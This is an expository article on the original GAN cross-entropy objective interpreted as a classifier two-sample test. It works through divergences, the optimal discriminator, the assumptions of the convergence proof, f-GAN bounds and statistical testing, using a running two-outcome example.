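# The original GAN objective as a two-sample test: cross-entropy losses and how they fail

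## Learning a distribution from samples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new data that resemble a given set of examples, such as photographs of faces. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator to make that harder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers have since brought GANs back as an added component of other generators, especially diffusion models.

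Generative modelling usually assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, p. For photographs, nobody can write p down, and training has only a finite set of samples from it. A generative model defines a second distribution, q, with adjustable parameters, and training should bring q close to p.

Suppose a data source emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, written p = (0.8, 0.2), and a half-trained generator has q = (0.4, 0.6), so it produces B far too often. A training algorithm has no access to p or q, only to samples of As and Bs drawn from them.

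The standard way to fit a distribution to examples is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In practice, this means maximizing the sum of log q(x) over the training examples. Suppose ten draws from the source split eight to two in favor of A. Their log-likelihood is 8 log 0.4 + 2 log 0.6 = −8.35 under q (logarithms are natural throughout) and 8 log 0.8 + 2 log 0.2 = −5.00 under p. Maximum likelihood would therefore raise the generator's probability of A until it reached 0.8. But this calculation requires the value of q(x) at each observed x.

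### Models with and without an explicit density

An explicit model lets us compute q(x), exactly or approximately, while an implicit model only lets us draw samples. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan point out in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) that implicit models are the natural choice in fields such as climate science and ecology, where people understand a mechanism well enough to simulate it and can use the simulator as the model.

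Explicit models provide a density but have other drawbacks. Dividing any positive function by its integral over all possible x gives a density, but for images that integral is infeasible to compute, and each family of explicit models avoids it differently. Autoregressive models split x into parts and predict each part from the ones before, so they must generate samples one part at a time. Goodfellow (2016) reported in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that WaveNet, a speech model of that year, needed two minutes of computation for one second of audio. Normalizing flows use an invertible network, so the noise must have as many dimensions as the data. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models provide only a bound on the likelihood or an approximation to it.

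A GAN's generator avoids these restrictions. It takes noise z from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and computes x = G(z) in a single pass. The network has to be differentiable but little else. The drawback is that we can't compute the density q(x). We would have to find all the values of z that G maps to the neighbourhood of x and add up their probability, and nobody can work out which values those are for a deep network. The density may not even exist. If a generator turns 128 random numbers into an image with 12,288 pixel values (64 × 64 in three colours), its outputs lie on a thin surface in the space of images. That surface has zero volume, so the distribution of outputs has no density.

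In the A/B case, a generator could draw z uniformly between 0 and 1 and output A whenever z falls below 0.4. Its probabilities are easy to read off because the recipe is one line long. (A real GAN could not learn this particular recipe. The output jumps from A to B, and the training method needs outputs that change smoothly.)

A GAN therefore cannot be trained directly by maximum likelihood, or evaluated in the usual way by computing the likelihood of held-out data. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that likelihood by placing a Gaussian on each generated sample and using the combined Gaussians as an approximate density. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the estimated held-out log-likelihood was 225 ± 2, against 214 ± 1.1 for the best of three other models. On a set of faces, the GAN came second. They warned that the estimate has fairly high variance and works badly in high dimensions,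 so these rankings deserve little weight today.

### The two-sample problem

A GAN does have samples from both distributions. In what statisticians call the two-sample problem, the task is to decide whether p and q are the same, given a set of draws from each. The null hypothesis, the default claim that the evidence may count against, is p = q. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder et al., 2026), a statistical reference for physicists, distinguishes this from the goodness-of-fit problem, in which one of the two distributions has a known formula.

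*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to test whether p = q with a classifier. One labels the samples by source, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If p = q, a sample contains no information about its label, so no classifier has an expected accuracy above one half on balanced data. An accuracy clearly above one half is therefore evidence against p = q.

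Measuring accuracy on held-out samples matters because a large network can memorize the labels of its training samples and score 100% on them even when p = q. A held-out accuracy near one half is only limited evidence that p = q, because the classifier may be too crude to detect a difference that exists.

With A and B, the best rule is to call every A real and every B generated. This rule correctly labels 80% of the real outcomes and 60% of the generated ones, or 70% overall when the two sources contribute equally.

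### Measures of difference

The density ratio p(x)/q(x) measures how much more likely a point x is under the data distribution than under the generator. For discrete outcomes, it is a ratio of probabilities.

| Outcome | p | q | p/q | log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | −1.099 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the last column over draws from the data:

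KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. Here it is 0.8 × 0.693 − 0.2 × 1.099 = 0.335. Ten times that is 3.35, exactly the gap between the two log-likelihoods of the ten draws above. The match holds in general: maximizing the expected log-likelihood is the same as minimizing KL(p || q), because the two differ only in sign and in a term that does not depend on q.

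Swapping p and q gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(q || p) = −0.4 × 0.693 + 0.6 × 1.099 = 0.382. Both directions are zero only when p = q, but they penalize different mistakes. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability or density. Suppose the generator stops producing B, so that q = (1, 0) and its support shrinks to A. Then KL(p || q) is infinite, because B occurs in the data but has zero probability under q. The reverse divergence falls from 0.382 to log(1/0.8) = 0.223, so the generator has improved by that measure even though it no longer produces B.

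The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their half-and-half mixture, m = ½p + ½q:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m)

The JSD is symmetric and ranges from 0 for equal distributions to log 2, about 0.693, for distributions whose supports do not overlap. With the original q = (0.4, 0.6), the mixture is (0.6, 0.4) and the JSD is 0.086.

Total variation has the most direct link to classification:

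TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For A and B, the total variation (TV) is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. In *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) prove that total variation is the largest gap any classifier can achieve between the share of real samples it labels real and the share of generated samples it labels real. Labeling A real and B generated achieves this gap, since 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With equal numbers of samples from each source, the lowest possible error rate is ½ − ½ TV, a textbook fact that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) restates. Here that is 30%, which matches the 70% accuracy found above. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that total variation is at least 2 × accuracy − 1 for any classifier, so even an imperfect one with a true accuracy of 65% shows that total variation is at least 0.3.

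All of these measures belong to one family, the f-divergences:

D_f(p || q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(p || q), f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation. The formula contains density ratios and no distances between points, so a generated image that narrowly misses the data can count the same as one that misses by a mile. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that this kind of measure runs into trouble when supports are disjoint or overlap only in part, which is a realistic prospect for generated images. The Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving probability mass from one distribution to the other, takes geometry into account and can remain informative there.

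Papers on image generation commonly report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained network called Inception extracts features from real and generated images, and FID is the distance between a Gaussian fitted to the real features and one fitted to the generated features, so lower is better. The score depends only on the means and covariances of the features. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes a batch of visual noise, optimized to match those means and covariances, that scored 24.7, while held-out real images scored 58.6.

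### The classifier's output and its loss

A neural classifier first computes an unrestricted number, the logit s. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

D = 1/(1 + exp(−s))

A logit of 0 gives D = ½, a logit of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a logit of −2.2 gives about 0.1. Solving for the logit gives s = log(D/(1 − D)), the logarithm of the odds that the sample is real.

Those odds equal the density ratio when the classifier outputs correct probabilities and the two sources contribute equal numbers of samples. In the A/B example, a mixture of 100 real and 100 generated outcomes in exactly the expected proportions contains 120 As, of which 80 are real. The correct probability that an A is real is therefore 2/3, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the logit is log 2 = 0.693. Of the 80 Bs, 20 are real, which gives D = ¼ and a logit of −1.099. These are the entries in the last column of the table.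 Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan derive the general rule from Bayes' theorem, which gives the density ratio as D/(1 − D) without computing p or q separately.

To get such probabilities, training needs a loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Binary cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With y = 1 for a real sample and y = 0 for a generated one, it is

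−(1/n) Σ [y log D(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − D(x))]

The loss on a real sample is 0.105 if D = 0.9 and 2.303 if D = 0.1, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A classifier that always answers ½ has a loss of log 2 = 0.693 per sample. Grosso and colleagues derive this loss by treating each label as the toss of a biased coin and applying maximum likelihood to the tosses. Although a GAN cannot compute the likelihood of its images, the likelihood of the labels "real" and "generated" is easy to compute.

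### Minimax games and Nash equilibrium

Ordinary training minimizes one loss over one set of parameters. A GAN has two networks with opposed objectives, a generator G and a discriminator D. Goodfellow and colleagues framed training as a minimax game over a value V(D, G), which measures how well the discriminator classifies. One player picks D to maximize V, and the other picks G to minimize it. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

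The solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose one player sets x to minimize V = x² − y² and the other sets y to maximize it. At x = y = 0, any move in x raises V and any move in y lowers it, so neither player gains by moving. This point is a saddle of V, not a minimum, so gradient descent on a single loss, which is designed to find minima, may have trouble finding it. Goodfellow considered the need to find an equilibrium the main new disadvantage of GANs compared with earlier generative models, and a harder problem than optimizing an objective. A GAN should reach the equilibrium q = p with D = ½ everywhere, where the generator has matched the data and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

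## The cross-entropy objective derived from binary classification

Take m real samples with the label 1 and m generated ones with the label 0. The probability that a classifier D gives to the full set of correct labels is a product, with a factor D(x) for each real sample and 1 − D(x) for each generated one. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, write the GAN problem in this form. Taking the logarithm and dividing by m gives

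(1/m) Σ log D(xᵢ) + (1/m) Σ log(1 − D(G(zᵢ)))

As m grows, the two averages approach expectations, and the result is the value function of Goodfellow and colleagues:

V(D, G) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

E_p and E_q are averages over draws from the data and from the generator. V is the classifier's log-likelihood per pair of samples, one real and one generated, so it equals −2 times the mean binary cross-entropy. Maximizing V over D is therefore ordinary classifier training. The generator minimizes V but can influence only the second term.

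Noise-contrastive estimation, a method from 2010, had already used the same function. Its "generated" samples come from a fixed noise distribution, and its classifier contains an explicit model of the data density, which training fits by maximizing V. *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* (Goodfellow, 2014) explains that a GAN drops the explicit model and trains the source of the fake samples instead.

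The interpretation of D depends on the classifier being trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples. If it were trained on twice as many generated samples as real ones, the correct probability that outcome A is real in the running example, with p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.6), would be 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 0.4) = ½, even though A is twice as likely under the data. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan give the density ratio for any class proportions, which can be used to correct for this. Without the correction, the game minimizes a weighted variant of the JSD.

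### The training algorithm

Algorithm 1 of the 2014 paper alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw m noise vectors and m real examples, and run the generator on the noise.
2. Compute V on these 2m samples and move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises it. Do steps 1 and 2 k times, with fresh samples each time.
3. Draw m new noise vectors and move the generator's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(G(z))). The gradient runs backward through the discriminator to the generated sample and from there into the generator, while the discriminator's parameters stay fixed.

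Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, meaning one discriminator update per generator update, which takes the least computation, and they used momentum for the updates. They didn't train the discriminator to completion each time because that would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting. They expected the discriminator to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. They also suggested training the generator to minimize −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))), which gives weak gradients early in training.

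The derivative of log D with respect to the logit is 1 − D, and that of log(1 − D) is −D. So in a discriminator step, each real sample pushes its logit up by 1 − D and each generated sample pushes its logit down by D. Suppose the discriminator for A and B has one free logit per outcome and both start at 0, so D = ½. The average push on A's logit is 0.8 × ½ − 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, and on B's it is 0.2 × ½ − 0.6 × ½ = −0.2. With a step size of 1, D moves to 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and V rises from −1.386 to −1.316. The pushes cancel when p(1 − D) = qD, which gives D = p/(p + q).

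### The optimal discriminator and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

The general proof goes point by point. For a fixed generator,

V(D, G) = Σ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))]

with an integral for continuous data. If D can take any value at each x independently of its values elsewhere, we can maximize each term separately. For positive a and b, the function a log y + b log(1 − y) is concave in y, and its derivative a/y − b/(1 − y) is zero at y = a/(a + b). Hence

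D*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

If a or b is zero, the maximum lies at an endpoint, and the same formula gives it. Where neither distribution puts any probability, D* can take any value. Biau and colleagues proved that D* is the only maximizer if the generator's density is positive almost everywhere.

To find the maximum of V, write m = ½p + ½q for the mixture again. Then D* = ½ p/m and 1 − D* = ½ q/m, so each logarithm splits into −log 2 and the logarithm of a ratio:

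max V = E_p[−log 2 + log(p/m)] + E_q[−log 2 + log(q/m)]
= −log 4 + KL(p || m) + KL(q || m)
= −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q)

The JSD is zero only when p = q, so a generator that minimizes max V over all distributions must match the data distribution exactly. At that minimum, D* = ½ and V = −log 4 ≈ −1.386. The JSD reaches its maximum, log 2, when the supports of p and q do not overlap. Max V is then 0, the value for a classifier that is always right with complete confidence.

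Dividing by −2 turns this into a statement about the classifier's loss. The lowest possible mean cross-entropy is log 2 − JSD, so

JSD(p, q) = log 2 − (optimal mean cross-entropy)

Since log 2 is the loss of a classifier that always outputs ½, the JSD is the most that looking at the sample can reduce the loss. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, call this reduction statistical information and trace the concept to a 1962 paper by DeGroot.

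For A and B, the optimal discriminator outputs 2/3 and ¼, and

V = 0.8 log(2/3) + 0.2 log(1/4) + 0.4 log(1/3) + 0.6 log(3/4) = −1.2137

The mean cross-entropy is half of 1.2137, or 0.6068, compared with 0.6931 for always guessing ½. The difference, 0.0863, equals the JSD computed from its definition in the previous section. The same discriminator, thresholded at ½, has the best possible accuracy, 70%. It beats a coin toss by 20 percentage points but removes only about an eighth of the cross-entropy.

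An imperfect discriminator has a higher expected loss than the optimal one, so log 2 minus its expected loss is a lower bound on the JSD. After the single gradient step above, the mean cross-entropy is 0.6581 and the bound is 0.035, well below 0.0863. The bound applies to the expected loss, which we can estimate from fresh samples, but not to the loss on training samples.

### What the convergence proof assumes

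The argument so far identifies the solution of the game but doesn't show that training reaches it. In Proposition 2 of the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues claim that q converges to p if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update to q improves the criterion max V.

The proof relies on convexity. For a fixed D, V is a linear function of the probabilities in q. The maximum over all D is thus a maximum of linear functions, which is convex, and a convex function has no local minima above its global one. At the current q, the slope of the linear function for D* is also a slope of the maximum. (Strictly, it is a subgradient, which generalizes the slope to points where the function has a kink.) A small enough step that lowers V with D fixed at D* therefore lowers the maximum too. In the example, moving 0.01 of probability from B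 to A lowers V by 0.0081 with D fixed, and by 0.0080 once we recompute the optimal D.

Real GAN training violates all of these premises.

Consider capacity, beginning with the discriminator. Suppose the data are −1 and +1 with equal probability and the generator always outputs 0. The supports are disjoint and the JSD is log 2. But if the discriminator's logit has the form a + bx, its best strategy is to set a = b = 0 and answer ½ everywhere, because any slope that helps at +1 hurts at least as much at −1. V then equals −log 4, the value at a perfect match, and the generator gets no signal. Balsubramani (2017), in *Linking Generative Adversarial Learning and Binary Classification*, puts the general point in a formula. For cross-entropy it amounts to

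lowest loss in the model class = log 2 − JSD + ε

where ε is the excess loss caused by the limited class of discriminators. Balsubramani expects ε to be small for rich networks. But ε depends on q as well as on the class, so a generator can also succeed by making its errors hard for this particular discriminator to detect, with no fall in the JSD.

The generator's capacity is limited too. Biau and colleagues consider the case in which the generator can represent p exactly uninteresting, because real data are too complex. Otherwise, the generator can at best reach the distribution in its family with the lowest JSD from p. They prove that exactly one such distribution exists if, among other conditions, the family is compact and convex. A convex family contains all mixtures of any two of its distributions, but the family generated by a neural network with a fixed architecture may not.

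When the model family does not contain p, the choice of divergence also determines which errors the fitted model makes. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. Minimizing the JSD gave a Gaussian that fitted only one part of the data well, while maximum likelihood gave one that covered all the data but put much of its probability where there were none. They could minimize the JSD directly because they knew the data density, and they warned that what a GAN optimizes in practice can be very different.

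The discriminator does not reach its optimum because k is small. In the A/B example, one step covered about 41% of the distance from V = −1.386 to the maximum. How much this matters depends on how far the generator moves between discriminator updates. Suppose the generator has improved to q = (0.7, 0.3), for which D* is 0.533 for A and 0.4 for B. If D now stays fixed, the generator lowers V most by producing only A, which takes V from −1.373 to −1.448. But against the best discriminator for the new q = (1, 0), V is −1.237, so the generator has moved further from the data while lowering its loss against the fixed D. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that too many generator updates without discriminator updates can make the generator map many values of z to the same output.

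Goodfellow later described this in terms of bounds. The generator's real criterion is the maximum of V over D. For any fixed D, V is at most this maximum, so each generator step reduces a lower bound on the criterion. In the convex setting, small steps with an optimal D still reduce the criterion itself. Without convexity, a step may only loosen the bound, and training may oscillate instead of converging. Goodfellow thought this could explain why GANs of the time underfitted their training sets, but had no direct evidence that it did.

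The objective is no longer convex when the updates apply to network parameters instead of the density. For example, the data might come from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and +3, while the generator produces a single Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and adjustable centre θ. The JSD then has two minima of about 0.21, near θ = −3 and θ = +3, and a higher value at θ = 0. There is no such barrier in the space of densities, where averaging the Gaussians at −3 and +3 gives the data distribution exactly, but no value of θ produces that average.

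Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that they optimize parameters rather than the density itself, and that this introduces multiple critical points. In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) proved that simultaneous gradient steps on the parameters converge geometrically near a saddle point where the objective is strongly convex in the generator's parameters and strongly concave in the discriminator's. The ideal equilibrium does not meet this condition. If D = ½ everywhere, V is −log 4 for every generator, so it is flat rather than strongly convex in the generator's parameters.

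### The 2014 experiments

Because the theory gave no guarantee for neural networks, the evidence for the method came from experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on MNIST, the Toronto Face Database (TFD) and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They scored the models trained on the first two with a Parzen-window estimate, the Gaussian-based likelihood estimate described in the previous section.

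| Model | MNIST | TFD |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

They called the measure the best they knew of, despite its drawbacks, and claimed only that their samples were at least competitive with those of the better existing models.

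The measure has worse problems than those drawbacks. On MNIST, Theis and colleagues found that samples from the true distribution scored 243, while a simple model based on k-means clustering scored 313. A measure that ranks cluster centres above real digits cannot show that one model is closer to the data than another. They also found that for image patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, the estimate stayed far from the true log-likelihood even with a very large number of samples. A later review, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), reports that another technique, annealed importance sampling, was two orders of magnitude more accurate. Regardless of these scores, the 2014 experiments showed that the algorithm could train a network to produce recognizable digits and faces, which the theory had not guaranteed.

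### Other classification losses and their divergences

The JSD appears in the theory because the discriminator's loss is cross-entropy. Let ℓ(1, D) be any loss on a real sample and ℓ(0, D) the loss on a generated one. At each x, the best discriminator minimizes p ℓ(1, D) + q ℓ(0, D). Factor out q, write u for the density ratio p/q, and define

f(u) = −min over D of [u ℓ(1, D) + ℓ(0, D)]

For every fixed D, the bracket is linear in u, so f is a maximum of linear functions and is therefore convex. Summing over x gives the discriminator's lowest total loss, −Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)), which is the negative of an f-divergence, up to a constant. Cross-entropy gives f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1). This makes f(1) = −log 4 instead of the usual 0, which accounts for the constant in the JSD formula.

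Statisticians knew of this correspondence well before GANs. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences*, derived the divergences that correspond to several common losses. The table shows four losses applied to the A/B example. The "reduction" is how much lower the mean loss is for the best classifier than for guessing.

| Loss | On a real sample | On a generated sample | Guessing | Best classifier | Reduction | What the reduction equals |
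|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log D | −log(1 − D) | 0.693 | 0.607 | 0.086 | JSD |
| Squared | (1 − D)² | D² | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.042 | ⅛ Σ (p − q)²/(p + q) |
| Exponential | √((1 − D)/D) | √(D/(1 − D)) | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.088 | ½ Σ (√p − √q)² |
| Error rate | 1 if D ≤ ½ | 1 if D > ½ | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | ½ TV |

The squared loss measures a multiple of the triangular discrimination, and the exponential loss measures the squared Hellinger distance. Values in the "reduction" column can't be compared across losses because each loss has its own scale.

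All four losses are proper, which means that reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. For the first three, it is the only report that does, so the trained discriminator also gives the density ratio. *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (2016) treats estimating class probabilities and estimating density ratios as equivalent problems. Under the error rate, any D above ½ is as good as 2/3 for outcome A, so minimizing errors shows which source is more likely, but not by how much. The error rate's gradient is also zero almost everywhere, which makes it useless for training.

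A loss need not be proper to yield a divergence, as a family of losses studied by Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses*, illustrates. They replace the logarithm with a power that depends on a parameter α, and the optimal discriminator becomes

D*(x) = p(x)^α/(p(x)^α + q(x)^α)

At α = 1 this is the original GAN. At α = ½ the game minimizes the squared Hellinger distance, up to constants, and as α goes to infinity it minimizes total variation. For outcome A, the discriminator outputs 0.59 at α = ½, 0.67 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 3, so only α = 1 gives the true probability. Welfert and colleagues also prove that every symmetric f-divergence corresponds to some symmetric classification loss, and that if a sequence of generators drives one of these divergences to zero, the others go to zero as well. If the generator can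 match the data, the choice of divergence therefore affects how training proceeds but not which distribution is optimal.

Symmetric losses, which treat the two labels alike, cannot produce an asymmetric measure such as KL(p || q). Nguyen and colleagues noted this limit for losses that depend only on the product of a ±1 label and the classifier's score. Reid and Williamson removed it by allowing losses that treat the labels differently. They proved that, for given class proportions, every f-divergence equals the reduction in risk for some loss.

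### f-GAN's variational bound

Nowozin and colleagues approached the same correspondence from the other end, choosing the divergence and deriving the training objective. Their tool is the convex conjugate of f,

f*(t) = max over u of [ut − f(u)]

A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so f can be recovered as f(u) = max over t of [tu − f*(t)]. Substituting this into the definition of an f-divergence and replacing the best t at each x by the output T(x) of a network gives

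D_f(p || q) ≥ E_p[T(x)] − E_q[f*(T(x))]

The right-hand side contains only averages, which we can estimate from samples without knowing the densities. Equality holds when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)), where f′ is the derivative of f. One network raises the bound to estimate the divergence, and the generator lowers it.

For KL(p || q), f(u) = u log u and f*(t) = exp(t − 1). In the A/B example, the optimal T is 1 + log(p/q), which is 1.693 for A and −0.099 for B. The bound is then 1.335 − 1 = 0.335, the exact KL divergence from the previous section. A rougher T of 1.5 for A and 0 for B gives 0.320, and a constant T of 1 gives 0. The original GAN objective comes from the f that corresponds to cross-entropy, for which f*(t) = −log(1 − exp(t)). With T = log D, the bound becomes E_p[log D] + E_q[log(1 − D)].

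Nowozin and colleagues tested the method on a problem small enough to solve exactly, fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians. The exact best mean was 1.01 for KL, 1.31 for the JSD and 1.58 for reverse KL, and adversarial training gave 1.03, 1.29 and 1.56. Training therefore approximately minimized the chosen divergence, and the choice clearly affected the fitted mean when the generator could not match the data. The generator had only two parameters and the batches had 1,024 samples, which made the problem much easier than image generation.

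The inequality has the same weakness as the original objective. A network can represent only some functions T, so the bound may lie well below the divergence, and a generator that lowers the bound may leave the divergence unchanged. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) shows that even on a toy problem of the same kind, the lower bound moves up and down throughout training, while an alternative upper bound falls consistently.

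## The discriminator compared with a statistical two-sample test

If a classifier's expected cross-entropy is below log 2, p and q differ. On a finite sample, though, the loss can fall below log 2 by chance even when p and q are the same. A statistical test adds a rule for deciding when the loss is too low to attribute to chance.

### The classifier two-sample test

The procedure of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, outlined earlier, trains a classifier on one part of the labelled samples and measures its accuracy on the rest, the test set. It then computes the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if p = q, and rejects p = q if the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, such as 5%.

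The distribution of a classifier's test accuracy is easy to calculate under the null hypothesis p = q. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, each prediction by any classifier is right with probability ½, so the number of correct predictions among n test samples has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n).

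Suppose a classifier labels 53% of 1,000 test samples correctly. The standard deviation of the accuracy under the null is √(1/4000) = 0.0158, so the result is z = 0.03/0.0158 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 3%. The test rejects p = q at the 5% level (cutoff 52.6%) but not at the 1% level (cutoff 53.7%).

The significance level limits false rejections. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when p and q really do differ. For a classifier with true accuracy ½ + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive

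power ≈ Φ((ε√n − ½ z_α)/√(¼ − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is the normal cutoff, 1.645 for a 5% level. If the true accuracy is 53%, a test on 1,000 samples has a power of only 60%, and one on 4,000 samples has 98%. In the running example, with p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.6), the best classifier is right 70% of the time, and 100 test outcomes already give a power above 99%.

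The formula treats ε as fixed, but ε depends on the training set. Using more of the data for training usually improves the classifier but leaves fewer samples for testing. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, reduce this tradeoff by cross-fitting, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set. Their method also assumes that the fitted classifier is stable under small changes to its training data. Randomness in training also affects the measured accuracy. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) splits the variance of this accuracy into a part from the finite test set, at most 1/(4n), and a part from the training run, and therefore includes the spread over repeated runs in its results.

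Accuracy is also misleading when the classes differ in size. A generator can supply any number of samples, but if 10,000 generated images are tested against 1,000 real ones, a classifier that labels every image "generated" is 91% accurate. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) uses the error rate in each class separately, which keeps the chance level at one half.

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that test samples are independent, and it uses only whether each sample was classified correctly. A permutation test drops the second restriction by allowing any score, such as the logit. It computes the difference between the mean scores of real and generated test samples, then shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the difference each time. If r of R shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + r)/(R + 1).

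*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibrating the test by shuffling the labels is valid at any sample size and for any trained network. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function that turns each test sample into a number. If p = q, those numbers all come from one distribution, so the true labelling is equivalent to another random shuffle and is unlikely to give one of the most extreme results. This holds however well the network is trained, so a badly trained network makes the test less able to detect a difference but does not cause extra false rejections.

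### Testing the samples of a GAN

Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied the test to DCGANs, which are early convolutional GANs, trained on photographs of bedrooms and faces. They varied the size of both networks and the length of training, from 1 to 200 passes through the data. They evaluated each model on 10,000 held-out examples.

On raw pixels, the tests had nearly perfect accuracy for every model, including those whose images looked good, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern that was enough to identify their images. The result was correct, since p and q did differ, but it was useless for choosing between models.

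Lopez-Paz and Oquab then passed all the images through a ResNet, a network trained to classify natural photographs, and ran the tests on its features. The accuracies now separated models with poor samples from models with good ones. They thought such rankings could help decide when to stop training and which model to keep, although they admitted that the rankings were hard to check objectively. Changing the features also changed the null hypothesis, from equal distributions of images to equal distributions of ResNet features.

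A generator that memorized the training set and reproduced it would score close to one half on this test, so a good score doesn't show that a model produces anything new.

### Why the log density ratio is the right statistic

Accuracy is a crude summary of what a classifier has learned. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 identifies a better one, the ratio p(x)/q(x). Suppose a sample x comes from either the real distribution p or the generated distribution q, and we have to decide which. If we limit the share of generated samples we mistakenly call real, then answering "real" when p(x)/q(x) exceeds a threshold recognizes as many real samples as any rule can within that limit.

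In the A/B example, the ratio is 2 for A and 1/3 for B. If the discriminator answers "real" for every A and no B, it mistakes 40% of generated outcomes for real ones and recognizes 80% of the real ones. If it answers "real" for two-thirds of the Bs and no As, it still mistakes 40% of generated outcomes for real ones, but recognizes only 13% of the real ones.

For several independent samples from one source, the density ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The optimal discriminator's logit is log(p/q), so the best statistic for a batch is the sum of its logits. If a batch contains six As and four Bs, a majority vote of the classifier's decisions favors the data by six to four. But the sum of logits is 6 × 0.693 − 4 × 1.099 = −0.24, which slightly favors the generator, because a B is stronger evidence for the generator than an A is for the data.

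Chen and Lei use the lemma to measure the separation of two distributions by ranking instead of counting. Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random sample from one source scores higher than a random sample from the other. The true density ratio maximizes it. The best AUC exceeds one half by at least a quarter and at most half of the total variation. For A and B, with ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.7, so the excess is 0.2, which is half of the total variation of 0.4.

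The lemma assumes that p and q are known, but in a two-sample problem neither is. It therefore specifies what the classifier should estimate but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. In *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026) tested this on a problem where the Neyman–Pearson limit has a formula. They trained a small network with cross-entropy to separate two four-dimensional Gaussians whose means were one standard deviation apart. During training, its two error rates came very close to the limit. On handwritten digits, the same kind of network stayed well short of the corresponding theoretical limit.

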